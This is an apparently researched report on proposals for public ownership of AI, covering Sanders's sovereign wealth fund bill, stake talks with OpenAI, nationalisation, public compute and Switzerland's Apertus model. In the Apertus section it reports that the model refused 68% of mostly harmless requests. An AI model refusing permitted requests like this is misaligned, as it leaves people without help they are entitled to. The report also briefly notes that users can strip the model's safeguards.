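| Universal basic compute: a free allowance of AI for everyone | None, unless people sell their allowance | None | Yes, up to the allowance | None |
| Tax on AI or its electricity | Part of profits, sales or spending | None | None | None |

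### Senator Sanders's bill

Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (US Senate, 2026) on June 18. It would create a sovereign wealth fund, a state-run investment fund whose returns go to the public budget or to citizens, and fill it with shares that AI companies would hand over as a tax. Bearer-Friend and Polcz, two law professors who had proposed such a tax, point out in *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left* that taxes do not have to be paid in cash. In 1929 the Supreme Court let Maryland collect one in oyster shells.

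The bill covers any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, AI computing equipment, advanced robotics, or models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. Besides OpenAI and Anthropic, that would include Nvidia, because of its chips, and could include a property company that leases out data centres. A site can count as an AI data centre even if nobody uses it for AI, provided it can draw more than 20 megawatts and has the powerful racks or liquid cooling that AI chips need.

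The $200 million threshold applies to sales, so a company above it would owe the tax even if it lost money. The threshold also creates a sudden jump in what companies owe. A company worth $4 billion would owe nothing with AI sales of $199 million, but $2 billion in shares with sales of $201 million.

AI companies with other businesses would have 90 days to separate the two. Google, for instance, would have to split its AI models and data centres from its search advertising, which relies on both. No firm in another line of business could hold the new AI company, so Amazon, which also runs shops and warehouses, would probably have to give up its stake in Anthropic.

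A company with 100 shares would create 100 new ones for the Treasury, which would then own half of the 200 shares, as the American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* explains. The forum is a centre-right think tank that opposes the bill. An investor with 10 shares would keep them, but their stake would fall from 10% of the company to 5%. The tax would cost the company no cash, and its existing shareholders would bear the loss.

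The same rule would apply whenever a company issued more shares, including shares paid to staff, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026). If the company gave its engineers 10 new shares, it would have to create another 10 for the Treasury. A company that handed over too few shares would face a penalty calculated as if the rate were 60%. Customers who spent more than about $25 million a year on AI would have to report their suppliers to help the tax authorities find companies that owe the tax, according to Sanders's summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*.

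The Treasury would receive half of every class of share, so founders could not keep control through stock with extra votes. A founder with 60% of the votes in a company would have 30% after the tax, and the public would have 50%.

### Who would vote the public's shares

A seven-member commission would vote the shares. The president would choose each member from a list drawn up by the Senate majority leader or the Speaker of the House, subject to Senate approval. Sanders's press release says the names would be bipartisan. The text allows no more than four members from one party, but the leaders of the majority in each house would control the lists. They would have to consult the other party's senior committee members on five of the seven seats, but would not have to consult anyone on the chair and vice-chair.

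Commissioners would serve for five years, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or misconduct. Nobody could join within two years of working for a covered company, or take a job with one within five years of leaving the commission. Under the bill, the commission's mandate would be to promote workers' welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. Its representatives on company boards could put those aims ahead of profit, and other shareholders could not sue them for doing so. The commission would have to publish its votes every three months and could not use its shares to coordinate competing companies.

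With exactly half the votes, the commission could block any measure that needs a majority of shareholder votes, but it would need support from at least one other shareholder to pass one. Before the bill came out, Sanders promised the public equal representation on each company's board in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*. The bill only requires the commission to elect as many directors as its shares allow, and that number would depend on each company's election rules.

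Sanders's bill has not advanced since the Senate sent it to the Finance Committee on the day he introduced it, and by mid-August it had no other sponsor, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50 (2026). It will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, after which Sanders would have to reintroduce it. Even if Congress then passed it, President Trump could veto it.

### Checking the $7 trillion

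Sanders's office says in its press release, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, that the fund would be worth about $7 trillion and could pay everyone in the United States more than $1,000 a year. The payment figure is consistent with the bill, which sets the annual payout at 5% of the fund's average value. On $7 trillion, that would be $350 billion, or roughly $1,020 each for about 342 million people, before the fund's running costs.

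The $7 trillion is harder to check because the press release does not list the companies behind it. If half of the companies' shares are worth $7 trillion, the companies must together be worth $14 trillion. In June 2026 OpenAI was worth an estimated $852 billion and Anthropic $965 billion, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Is President Trump About to Buy a Stake in OpenAI?* (2026). Half of their combined value is only about $0.9 trillion.

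Estimates differ mainly because they count different companies. The People's Policy Project counts OpenAI, Anthropic and a new company for Google's Gemini models, and values the public's half at over $1 trillion. Adding xAI and the AI divisions of Microsoft, Amazon and Meta could bring the public's half to about $2.5 trillion if those businesses and Gemini were together worth a little over $3 trillion, which is a guess because none of them has its own share price. To reach $7 trillion, Sanders's office must also have counted chip makers and cloud computing, which the bill covers. Nvidia alone is worth several trillion dollars.

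| Companies counted | Total value | Public half | 5% payout per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic and Gemini | About $2 trillion | About $1 trillion | $146 |
| The same, plus xAI and the AI divisions of Microsoft, Amazon and Meta | About $5 trillion | About $2.5 trillion | $365 |
| All the companies in Sanders's estimate | $14 trillion | $7 trillion | $1,023 |

The fund would also need cash to pay anyone. Sanders told reporters that the money would come from company dividends but acknowledged that many AI companies are not profitable, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). Private investors would own the other half of the shares and receive the same dividend per share, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year for the fund to collect $350 billion. That is close to the $770 billion that Epoch AI expects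 the hyperscalers to spend on capital investment in 2026. If the companies instead paid out 1% of their value, slightly less than the average for large American companies, the fund would receive $70 billion, or about $205 a person.

The fund could raise more by selling shares, but it is unclear whether the bill allows this. Roll Call reports that the fund could not sell, though the bill's text only bars payouts that *require* a sale. Bearer-Friend and Polcz expect the fund to sell shares regularly and say it could do so without weakening its influence. But if it sold 5% of its holding every year, its stake would fall from 50% to 47.5% after one year, too little to block a measure by itself, and to about 30% after ten years.

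The bill also does not guarantee anyone a cheque. It authorises Congress to spend the 5%, so Congress would have to approve the money each year and could spend it on housing or health care instead. If share prices halved, the fund would halve too, and the payment would drop to about $510. The press release says the companies would bear such losses and the government would not, which is true only in the sense that the government would not have paid for the shares.

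### Talks about a smaller federal stake

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested a public stake to the Trump administration in 2025, a year before Sanders's bill. In early July 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI might give the government 5% of its shares and hoped other developers would do the same. Google, Meta and Anthropic had not said they would join, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI floats 5 percent government stake days after Washington delayed GPT-5.6*.

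At OpenAI's June valuation, 5% of the company would be worth about $43 billion. A fund that paid out 5% of this each year would give every American about $6. If Anthropic and xAI gave the same share, the payment would rise to about $15.

Trump liked the idea of making the public "a partner" in AI, but his advisers disagreed about who should hold the shares. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put them into Trump Accounts, investment accounts for children that Congress created in 2025, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a wealth fund, according to Semafor's *Trump advisers weigh structure of potential AI stakes*. The choice affects control as well as money, because a wealth fund could vote all its shares together, whereas millions of children with a few dollars of stock each would have no practical influence over a company. Anthropic has supported a similar system of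 personal accounts, with priority for people whose jobs AI threatens, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026).

By July the talks had produced no agreement. Semafor reported that Microsoft and Meta were unenthusiastic about the idea. The administration could buy a stake in Intel without a new law because Congress had already provided money for chip makers, but Axios thought a deal with AI developers would probably need an act of Congress. The administration also had no fund to hold the shares. In February 2025 Trump ordered officials to plan one, but Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute notes in Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity* that an executive order cannot create it.

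Bearer-Friend and Polcz expect any voluntary deal to produce non-voting shares or a revenue-sharing contract, either of which a later administration could cancel. Such a deal would transfer some income and nothing else.

Altman has also suggested "universal basic compute", which would give every citizen an allowance of AI tokens to spend, sell or donate, according to Quartz. This would transfer the right to use AI but no ownership. The AI company would still decide what its model did and, unless a law set the price, how much the allowance was worth.

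### Nationalising the developers

With full nationalisation, the government would take over whole companies and hold all four rights. In August 2026 Schneier and Sanders (the data scientist, not the senator) proposed this for OpenAI and Anthropic if investors abandon them. Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* likewise argues that if taxpayers have to rescue the industry, they should own it afterwards. Senator Sanders's bill, by contrast, would ban using its fund to bail out failing companies.

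Schneier and Sanders propose splitting each company in two. One part would develop models and work like a national laboratory, supervised by Congress. The American government owns laboratories that design nuclear weapons and study energy, and pays universities or companies to run most of them. The new laboratories would publish more about their models, train them only on properly licensed data and take no money from advertisers. Researchers would earn civil service salaries, far less than leading AI researchers now make. The plan would also end the race between companies to train ever larger models. Training runs would be approved according to their cost and their benefit to the public.

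The other part would run the computers that answer people's questions. Schneier and Sanders compare it to a public electricity or water company, with local or regional owners, customers all over the country and strict rules on prices. A town might own the machines, but the national laboratory would decide how the model behaved.

OpenAI and Anthropic own hardly any computers. Under the plan, a government that bought both companies would get their models, their staff if they stayed, and contracts to rent chips from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. It would still have to buy or build data centres for its new utilities, or keep paying the current owners to use theirs.

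### From Morozov's data to public data centres

The demand to socialise data centres predates the AI boom. *Socialize the Data Centres* is a 2015 New Left Review interview with the technology critic Evgeny Morozov (Morozov, 2015). He recalls that in the 1960s engineers at MIT and elsewhere imagined computing as a public utility, with a giant central computer serving people's homes as a power station does. Morozov says that cloud computing now works much like this, but that its owners reject the comparison because it might encourage people to ask for public control.

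Morozov writes more about data than about buildings, despite the title. He argues that Google's advantage comes mainly from its knowledge of its users, and that one provider with all of someone's data can serve them better than two hundred providers with a little each. He therefore thinks that breaking Google up would make its services worse, and that taxing it would not reduce its power. He would make it illegal to sell personal data. Citizens would own their data collectively, and companies would pay for a licence to see parts of it. A group of publicly run services could then replace Google, though Morozov does not want the state to run everything and thinks citizens could manage some of the data themselves.

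Current proposals for public data centres focus much more on the machines. A city could buy a data centre and run it as a utility. Utilities normally set prices by adding up their costs and dividing by what they sell. Suppose a city spends $1.5 billion on a data centre with 36,000 chips and expects it to last five years. It has to recover $300 million a year, plus about $110 million for power, staff and interest. If customers rent the chips 80% of the time, the city sells about 252 million chip-hours a year and has to charge $1.63 for each. If newer chips make these worthless after three years, the price rises to $2.42. Water companies rarely face this problem, because their pipes can last for decades.

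The town could instead own only the land and building, and lease them to an AI company that brings its own chips. The town could set rules on noise, water and power, and collect rent, but the tenant would control what the computers did. Holly Buck proposes regulating AI as a public utility, which can leave companies privately owned. Officials limit their prices and can require them to serve everyone, but shareholders keep the profits.

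A national or state government could also own compute and share it. It would buy chips and let universities, public agencies or small companies apply for time on them, free or at cost. Schneier and Sanders point out that Germany and Australia already give the public access to national supercomputers for running AI models. Officials would decide who could use such a system, but private companies would keep their own computers.

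A public option goes further by offering a finished service, such as a chatbot that anyone can use instead of ChatGPT or Claude. Its operator needs a model as well as computers. It could train one, as Swiss public institutions did with Apertus, or download an open-weight model. Someone who disliked a private company's prices or rules could switch to the public service, but the government would gain no votes in that company and no income from it.

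### Independent trusts

Some socialists want to end private ownership of AI but do not trust the government with it. Jacobin's *Put AI Under Social Ownership for Social Purposes* proposes purpose trusts, which hold property for an aim rather than for named people, as an ordinary trust does. The trustees have to follow that aim even if another course would earn more. One AI company might belong to a trust for medical research and another to a trust for education, so no single authority would set the priorities for all AI companies.

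The rights a trust gives the public depend on its founding document. The document could require profits to go to the public budget or to research, or forbid profits altogether. It also has to set out who chooses the trustees. If the trustees choose their own successors, voters have no more control over the company than before.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust already separates control from profit to a limited extent. The trustees hold a special class of stock that lets them elect most of the company's directors, but private investors are entitled to the profits. Senator Sanders's bill would take half of every class of share, so it would apparently give the Treasury half of this special stock.

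### Taxes instead of ownership

A government can take part of the income from AI without owning anything. The United States already taxes company profits at 21%. Roll Call reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested funding long-term income support through taxes on AI companies or a higher capital gains tax. Axios lists other proposals, including a share of AI companies' pre-tax income, a tax on every token and Bill Gates's 2017 idea of taxing robots that replace workers. Schneier and Sanders have called for a tax on AI computation.

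These taxes would fall on different companies. A profit tax collects nothing from a developer that loses money, however much its shares are worth. A token tax collects from every sale, but it is proportionally larger for cheaper models. A tax of $1 per million tokens adds 10% to the price of a model that charges $10 per million, and doubles the price of one that charges $1. People who run a model on their own laptop would probably avoid the token tax, because nobody counts their tokens.

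An energy tax is easier to collect, since utilities already meter the electricity. American data centres used roughly 190 billion kilowatt-hours in 2024, so a tax of 1 cent per kilowatt-hour would have raised about $1.9 billion, or less than $6 a person. The tax would add 1.4 cents to an hour's use of a chip that draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling. Raising the $350 billion that Senator Sanders hopes to pay out would have required a tax of about $1.84 per kilowatt-hour, roughly ten times what households pay for electricity. The tax would also fall on data centres that handle email and banking, unless officials could separate their electricity use from that of AI.

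## What public ownership would and would not achieve

Several governments already own computers that can train AI models, and Swiss universities have used one to build a model that anyone can download. These projects show what a public owner can do with AI, but none of them involves buying an AI company. The best evidence on what buying one would achieve comes from state-owned firms in other industries.

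### Switzerland's Alps and Apertus

Alps, a supercomputer in Lugano, cost about 100 million Swiss francs. CSCS, the national supercomputing centre that houses it, has 140 employees and gets its core funding from the Swiss government (CSCS, 2026). Alps contains 10,752 of Nvidia's GH200 chips and ranked among the world's ten most powerful supercomputers in 2025, according to *Apertus* (2025), the technical report on the first Swiss model. For training, each GH200 performs about as well as one H100.

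The two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built Apertus with the centre and released it in September 2025. Version 1.5 followed in July 2026, in sizes of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team trained the model only on openly available data. If a website asked AI companies not to use its pages, the team also removed copies collected before the request. The team published the data, the code and a charter of the values it wanted the model to follow.

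The project received 9 million chip-hours for version 1.5, as much as Alps provides in five weeks. That would cost about $15 million at $1.63 per chip-hour, the break-even price for the imaginary city data centre described earlier. SwissCommunity reports that a journalist who called the first version a waste of money put its cost at ten million francs. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, or $15 million every three hours or slightly more.

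Apertus is very good at some things that commercial developers neglect. In a blind test, bilingual volunteers rated translations from German into Sursilvan, a variety of Romansh. The smaller Apertus 1.5 model scored 77 out of 100, while two European competitors scored 3.5 and 0. Apertus is much weaker on general knowledge. The larger model answered 23% of a set of short factual questions correctly and 60% incorrectly. It also refused 68% of a set of mostly harmless requests that sound dangerous, up from 3% before the team's later rounds of training.

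*Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports that people had downloaded Apertus more than four million times by September 2026, but downloads are a poor measure of use. The Apertus team knew of at least 70 organisations running it. The canton of Ticino chose it to translate official documents, including sensitive ones from its migration office. Liip, a Zurich software agency, tested it for a service that answers citizens' questions and decided it was not ready for clients. An engineer at Artificialy, which uses Apertus, estimated that the first version was about two years behind the best American models when it came out.

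The public can use Apertus through Public AI, a non-profit that runs publicly built models. Amazon's cloud business and Intel are among the partners that supply it, so a public model does not always run on public machines. Apertus's developers have far fewer users to learn from than OpenAI. In September they arranged to receive feedback that users of Lumo, a chatbot from the Swiss company Proton, choose to share (Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (2026)).

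### Public computers in other countries

The United States began a pilot of its National AI Research Resource in January 2024. The pilot gives researchers and teachers time on existing federal supercomputers and on equipment contributed by companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft. It has supported several hundred projects. In 2023 a federal task force estimated that a full version would cost $2.6 billion over six years. Anthropic now spends that much on computing in less than four weeks.

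Britain spent £225 million on Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol that has 5,448 GH200 chips and opened fully in July 2025. The European Union has much larger plans. By late 2025 it had chosen 19 "AI factories", public supercomputing centres that give start-ups and researchers computing time and technical help. One of them uses JUPITER, a German machine with about 24,000 GH200 chips. The EU also wants "gigafactories" with around 100,000 advanced chips each, but these depend heavily on private investors, who will expect a say in how the chips are used.

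The table estimates how long each machine would need for two training runs if it did nothing else. One takes 10²⁵ operations, the threshold in the EU's AI Act. The other is 60 times larger, about the size of the biggest commercial runs. The estimates assume 3 × 10¹⁴ operations per chip per second, close to the best speeds that Xu and colleagues measured on Alps. A gigafactory with newer chips would be faster.

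| Machine | Chips | Run of 10²⁵ operations | Run of 6 × 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI | 5,448 | 71 days | 12 years |
| Alps | 10,752 | 36 days | 6 years |
| JUPITER | About 24,000 | 16 days | 2.6 years |
| Planned EU gigafactory | About 100,000 | 4 days | 8 months |

Epoch AI estimates that Google owns about 5 million H100-equivalents, 465 times as many as Alps has. The unit is rough, but no plausible correction would close that gap. Alps can train a model like the larger Apertus from scratch in just over three weeks, but it cannot train a rival to the newest commercial models before they are obsolete.

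Even these times are underestimates, because scientists in other fields share Alps. The Apertus team never had more than about a quarter of it for version 1.5. For two weeks mid-project, another group needed the whole machine, and the team could train only at night and at weekends.

Answering questions is a more realistic use for a machine of this size. By the same rough estimate that 58,000 chips could produce a billion long replies a day, Alps could produce about 185 million, or about 20 for each person in Switzerland. That would take the whole machine, so scientists would have to stop their other work on it.

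A government can also offer public AI without training a model from scratch. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), co-written by someone who helped lead Apertus, recommends that governments consider adapting an open model. Adapting a model costs far less, and the government keeps its own copy, which no supplier can withdraw. Singapore has adapted several models, including Apertus, to serve speakers of Southeast Asian languages.

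Publishing a model still leaves out people who have no computer powerful enough to run it. The United Nations University report *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026) stresses that an open licence does not guarantee access. An international alliance certifies software as a "digital public good", but no AI system had qualified when the report came out.

### Would a public owner steer AI for the public?

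Supporters of public ownership expect it to give voters more say over what AI companies do. The People's Policy Project argues that an owner can act faster and more precisely than a regulator, which may have to wait years for a new law. For example, it notes that Donald Trump, as president, stopped the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federal power company, from outsourcing some computing jobs and used the government's golden share in U.S. Steel to keep a plant in Illinois open.

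The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, treats the same steel plant as a warning. It says the plant was unprofitable and fears that officials with similar power over an AI company would use that power to control what chatbots say. The two accounts are compatible, because the government helped the plant's workers at the expense of the company's owners. It could do so without owning half the company because one special share gave it a veto.

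The TVA's record in Memphis is less encouraging. The city owns the local electricity utility, which buys its power from the TVA. In November 2024 the TVA's board approved 150 megawatts for xAI's data centre while residents were protesting against the company's gas turbines. Public ownership of the power supply gave those residents no veto. The president appoints the TVA's directors, who are responsible for seven states and also want to sell electricity.

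Norway owns 54% of the telecommunications company Telenor, 67% of the energy company Equinor and 34% of the bank DNB. Its ministers vote at shareholder meetings but leave commercial decisions to the boards. This keeps politicians from using the companies for favours, but it also limits what the public can make the companies do. After the 2021 coup in Myanmar, Telenor sold its business there to a buyer whose local partner had links to the military. Campaigners objected because the sale included the records of millions of customers, but it went ahead even though the Norwegian state owned most of Telenor.

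Apertus is better evidence that a public body can steer AI. Its developers chose to support Romansh, respect website owners' wishes and publish their data, and they accepted that this would make the model weaker. But they had those aims from the start, whereas a government that bought half of OpenAI would be joining a company that had spent years pursuing growth, and would share ownership with private shareholders who wanted that to continue.

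### Would a state that profits from AI regulate it weakly?

Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders think public ownership could give companies more influence over the government. *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) gives the example of a public fund that owns shares in Nvidia. If Nvidia doubled in value, so would the fund's stake, so the fund's managers would want Nvidia to sell as many chips as possible. Schneier and Sanders expect a government with such a stake to remove regulations, suppress competition and tolerate the exploitation of workers. They would rather tax data centres' energy use and build a public AI service.

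The size of this conflict can be estimated from the public's share of company profits. The federal government already takes 21% in tax. If a public fund owned half of an AI company, the fund would also have a claim on half of the remaining 79%. The public would then bear about 60% of any profit lost to a new safety rule (21 + 39.5), almost three times its current share.

Sanders and Schneier's main example is Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which owns shares in oil companies but has not made them greener. This is weak evidence about what a 50% owner could do. The fund invests only abroad and owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares, so it can rarely decide a vote. The People's Policy Project points out that Norway holds its large stakes in companies such as Equinor outside the fund, for strategic reasons.

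A more recent Norwegian decision better supports Sanders and Schneier. The fund excludes some companies on ethical grounds, such as those involved in serious human rights abuses. In November 2025 Norway's parliament suspended new exclusions while it reviewed the rules. The government had warned that the rules might force the fund to sell its very profitable shares in the largest American technology companies.

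The People's Policy Project replies that critics contradict themselves when they say a state owner will both chase profits and overregulate companies. It thinks the outcome depends on what the officials in charge want. Some state companies earn large profits, while others, such as the US Postal Service, lose money to provide a service. This is true, but the same government could still neglect safety when it needs money and interfere with hiring before an election.

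Evidence also suggests that regulators treat public owners more leniently. David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro compared thousands of public and private power plants, hospitals and water utilities in *When Governments Regulate Governments* (2016). The public power plants and hospitals were 9% more likely to break clean air rules, and the public water utilities had 14% more health violations. Regulators were also slightly less likely to punish the public facilities. This may be partly because fining a city only moves money from one public budget to another, and a city council cannot easily close its waterworks.

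Taxes create a milder version of the same problem. Norway taxes oil profits at 78% and collects far more from this tax than from Equinor's dividends, so it would depend on oil even if it sold Equinor. A tax on data centres' electricity would likewise give Congress a reason to want more data centres. The conflict grows with the share of public money that comes from AI, whether through ownership or taxes.

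Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, objects that ownership would also give the government an incentive to make sure AI companies never failed. Senator Sanders's bill would stop his fund from paying for a bailout, but a later Congress could find the money elsewhere. However, Congress might rescue a large AI company even if the government owned none of it, as it rescued private banks in 2008.

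### Does ownership hand power to whoever governs?

The economist Dean Baker, quoted by the People's Policy Project, asks why anyone on the left would want to give Trump more power over companies. He says Trump already uses the government to enrich his family and to make private businesses silence his critics. R Street has a similar fear about any president. It cites findings by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, that state-owned companies suffer from "politically motivated ownership interference" and can become sources of jobs and money for politicians' allies.

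The People's Policy Project answers that private ownership has not protected companies from Trump. Baker's example concerns the television network CBS, in which the government has no stake. The government also had no stake in Anthropic when it forced the company to withdraw Fable 5. The group says Trump has done little with the companies the government does own.

That last claim understates what happened at the TVA. In 2025 Trump dismissed several of its directors without needing to prove that they had done anything wrong. This left the board with too few members to make major decisions for months.

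Private companies are easier for the government to bully than their defenders admit, but they can fight back in ways that a state-owned company probably cannot. In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic refused the government's terms, sued, and persuaded a judge that officials had probably punished it for its speech. If the government had held half the votes, it could have refused to re-elect the directors who approved the lawsuit. A shareholder does not have to give reasons for a vote or find a law that permits it.

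The Constitution would provide some protection. In 1995 the Supreme Court ruled that the First Amendment binds Amtrak, the passenger railway, because the government created it for public purposes and appoints most of its directors. If the same rule covered a nationalised AI company, users could sue it for suppressing their political views, which they cannot sue OpenAI for today. But the rule might not cover a company if the government chose only half its board.

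The risk of government censorship depends mostly on how much of the industry the government owns. If it ran one chatbot among many, people who suspected political bias could switch to another. They would have few alternatives of the same quality if the government owned every leading developer, and a president who gained control of those developers could influence what hundreds of millions of people read. R Street's worry about censorship is therefore a good argument against nationalising the whole industry, but a much weaker one against a public option.

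R Street also predicts that public ownership would stifle competition. It cites Alfred Kahn, an economist who helped abolish the agency that set American airline fares and routes, because the agency protected existing airlines from new ones. Those airlines were private, so the example counts less against public ownership than against some kinds of regulation, including proposals to regulate private AI companies as utilities.

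### What would change for workers?

Some socialists oppose public ownership of AI because they think it would not prevent the technology's main harm. Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* argues that workers can bargain for good pay because employers need their knowledge. AI gives employers a cheaper source of that knowledge, so workers lose bargaining power whoever owns the AI company.

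The change-of-owner test supports much of this argument. A law firm that replaces its paralegals with a chatbot to save on wages would do the same if the government owned the chatbot. More firms might do it if the public service were free.

A public owner could refuse to sell AI for some purposes or charge employers more when they use it to replace staff. This would be hard to enforce, because a developer rarely knows whether a customer has dismissed anyone, and an employer could switch to an open-weight model.

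Public ownership could still compensate workers. Edlich and Slok put the wage growth that workers have lost to AI at $28 billion a year, or about $4,800 for each worker affected. Senator Sanders's fund might collect $70 billion in modest dividends. If Congress divided that money equally among all Americans, each of those workers would get only $205. If it paid only people who had lost income, it could cover the whole loss more than twice over. How Congress distributed the money would therefore matter more to these workers than the size of the fund. A tax that raised the same amount could pay for the same compensation.

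But money would not restore their bargaining power. Jacobin's *Don’t Just Nationalize AI. Democratize It* argues that the people AI affects most, including workers whose jobs it threatens, should help decide how companies develop and use it. It argues against trusting elected officials to decide for them, and notes that Trump also favours a government stake in AI companies.

Giving workers seats on company boards is one way to do this, but German evidence suggests modest results. In *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021), Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining studied a 1994 reform that exempted new German companies from giving workers a third of the seats on their supervisory boards but kept the requirement for older ones. They found no effect on wages or on the share of income going to workers. A third of the seats is too few to win a vote, so workers with a majority might achieve more.

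Unions have won more direct control over AI without an ownership stake. After a strike in 2023, the Writers Guild of America got film and television studios to agree not to require writers to use AI. The agreement binds the employers who decide how to use the technology, which a public stake in OpenAI would not do. However, it protects only people with a strong union, and most American workers don't have one.

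### Buildings, chips, models and companies

Governments could own any part of the industry without owning the rest. The table shows what each kind of ownership would probably do about the main complaints against AI.

| What the public owns | Local harm | Income | Access | Political power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A data centre building | Could reduce noise, water use and pollution | Rent | Little change if an AI company leases it | Some leverage over the tenant when the lease ends |
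| Chips | Little change | Fees, often only enough to cover costs | Wider, mainly for researchers and small firms | Users depend less on hyperscalers |
| A model | None | Little or none if it is free | Wider for anyone who can run it or use a public service | Users can leave private chatbots, but officials could bias the public one |
| An AI company | Little, because most developers rent their data centres | A share of profits and of any rise in value | Wider only if the owner puts access ahead of profit | Could stop the company's lobbying, but gives officials more power |

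Buying a data centre is an expensive way to protect its neighbours. The imaginary city in the last section paid $1.5 billion for one, whereas it would have cost Shelby County's health department almost nothing to require xAI to get permits for its turbines. Ownership makes more sense for a town that wants the rent or a say in which tenant moves in.

Alps does little harm to its neighbours, largely because of its size and location. Its chips draw about 7 megawatts, far below the 50-megawatt threshold for New York's pause, and cold water from Lake Lugano cools them (PSI's *Merlin-7*). A public data centre large enough to compete with Google would need as much power and cooling as a private one.

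Public chips and models are the best way to widen access, and they cost much less than buying AI companies. A researcher who gets time on Alps or Isambard-AI can do work she could not otherwise afford. Sanders and Schneier hope that public models will also force private companies to behave better, since customers could leave. There is little sign of this yet. Apertus is too far behind for most ChatGPT users to switch, so it puts little pressure on OpenAI.

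If the main aim is to share income, owning AI companies has one clear advantage over taxing their profits, because the public would gain from rising share prices even if a developer spent everything it earned on chips. But the public would also lose money if the boom ended.

None of these forms of ownership would do much to reduce political spending. A public owner might have stopped Anthropic from giving $20 million to Public First Action, but Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and Greg Brockman gave their millions to Leading the Future as individuals. Taking half of their shares in AI companies would make them less rich, but they could still spend their remaining money on politics. Limits on political donations would reduce this spending more directly, although the Supreme Court has made such limits very hard to pass.

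### Which safeguards the evidence supports

Public owners do better when politicians cannot easily replace the people in charge. Norway's companies benefit from this protection, and the TVA shows what can happen without it. In the United States, writing such protection into law may not be enough. Senator Sanders's bill would let the president remove commissioners only for reasons such as neglect of duty. But in May 2025 the Supreme Court allowed Trump to keep members of two federal employment boards out of office while they challenged their dismissals, even though the law gave them similar protection. A safer design, if the courts allowed it, would let several institutions, such as Congress, the states and workers' organisations, each appoint some of the directors.

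A board independent enough to ignore the president may also ignore voters, as Telenor's customers in Myanmar found when they appealed to the company's owner. The owner therefore needs to set a few clear aims in advance, such as protecting users' data, and let the board decide how to meet them.

Public disclosure helps outsiders notice when a board neglects its aims. Norway's wealth fund publishes its holdings and, five days before each shareholder meeting, announces how it will vote. The Apertus team publishes its training data and reports its model's poor results as well as its good ones. Few private developers disclose this much about their data. But disclosure did not stop Norway's parliament from suspending the fund's ethical exclusions, so someone outside the government also needs the power to object.

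Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, looks for such rules in the work of the political economist Elinor Ostrom, who studied fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that their users had managed for generations without a private owner or direct state control. The successful ones tended to have clear limits on who could use the resource, a say for users in changing the rules, monitors who answered to the users, penalties that grew with repeated offences and cheap ways to settle disputes.

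Those rules suit a shared supercomputer well. Its users are a known group, and chip-hours used by one project are unavailable to the others, like water drawn from a canal. Apertus already takes a significant share of Switzerland's public computing, and its community lead, Oleg Lavrovsky, told Ibrahim that people disagree about how to divide that computing. Ostrom's rules would give scientists on other projects a vote on the division and a way to appeal it. The rules fit a company like OpenAI less well, because its billion users do not know one another and many people affected by AI never use it.

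Dividing control has the best support. Konisky and Teodoro's findings suggest that the agency that owns an AI company should not also regulate it, and that the regulator should be able to impose substantial penalties. The OECD also advises governments to separate ownership from regulation. Separating them would leave at least one group of officials with no reason to protect the company's profits, although the government would still have a financial interest in the company.

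Lu and colleagues also advise governments to use several suppliers of software, chips and energy so that they don't depend on any one. Switzerland has not managed this with its Alps supercomputer, which needs American chips. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced limits on how many advanced chips Switzerland could import, and these would have taken effect if the Trump administration had not changed the policy.

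The Swiss have done better with the model, because anyone who has downloaded Apertus can keep running it even if a future Swiss government closes the project or changes the charter. No government could withdraw those copies with a letter, which is how the United States withdrew Fable 5. Users can also remove the model's safeguards. That is tolerable for a model as limited as Apertus but would be much riskier for one that could find and exploit serious software flaws.
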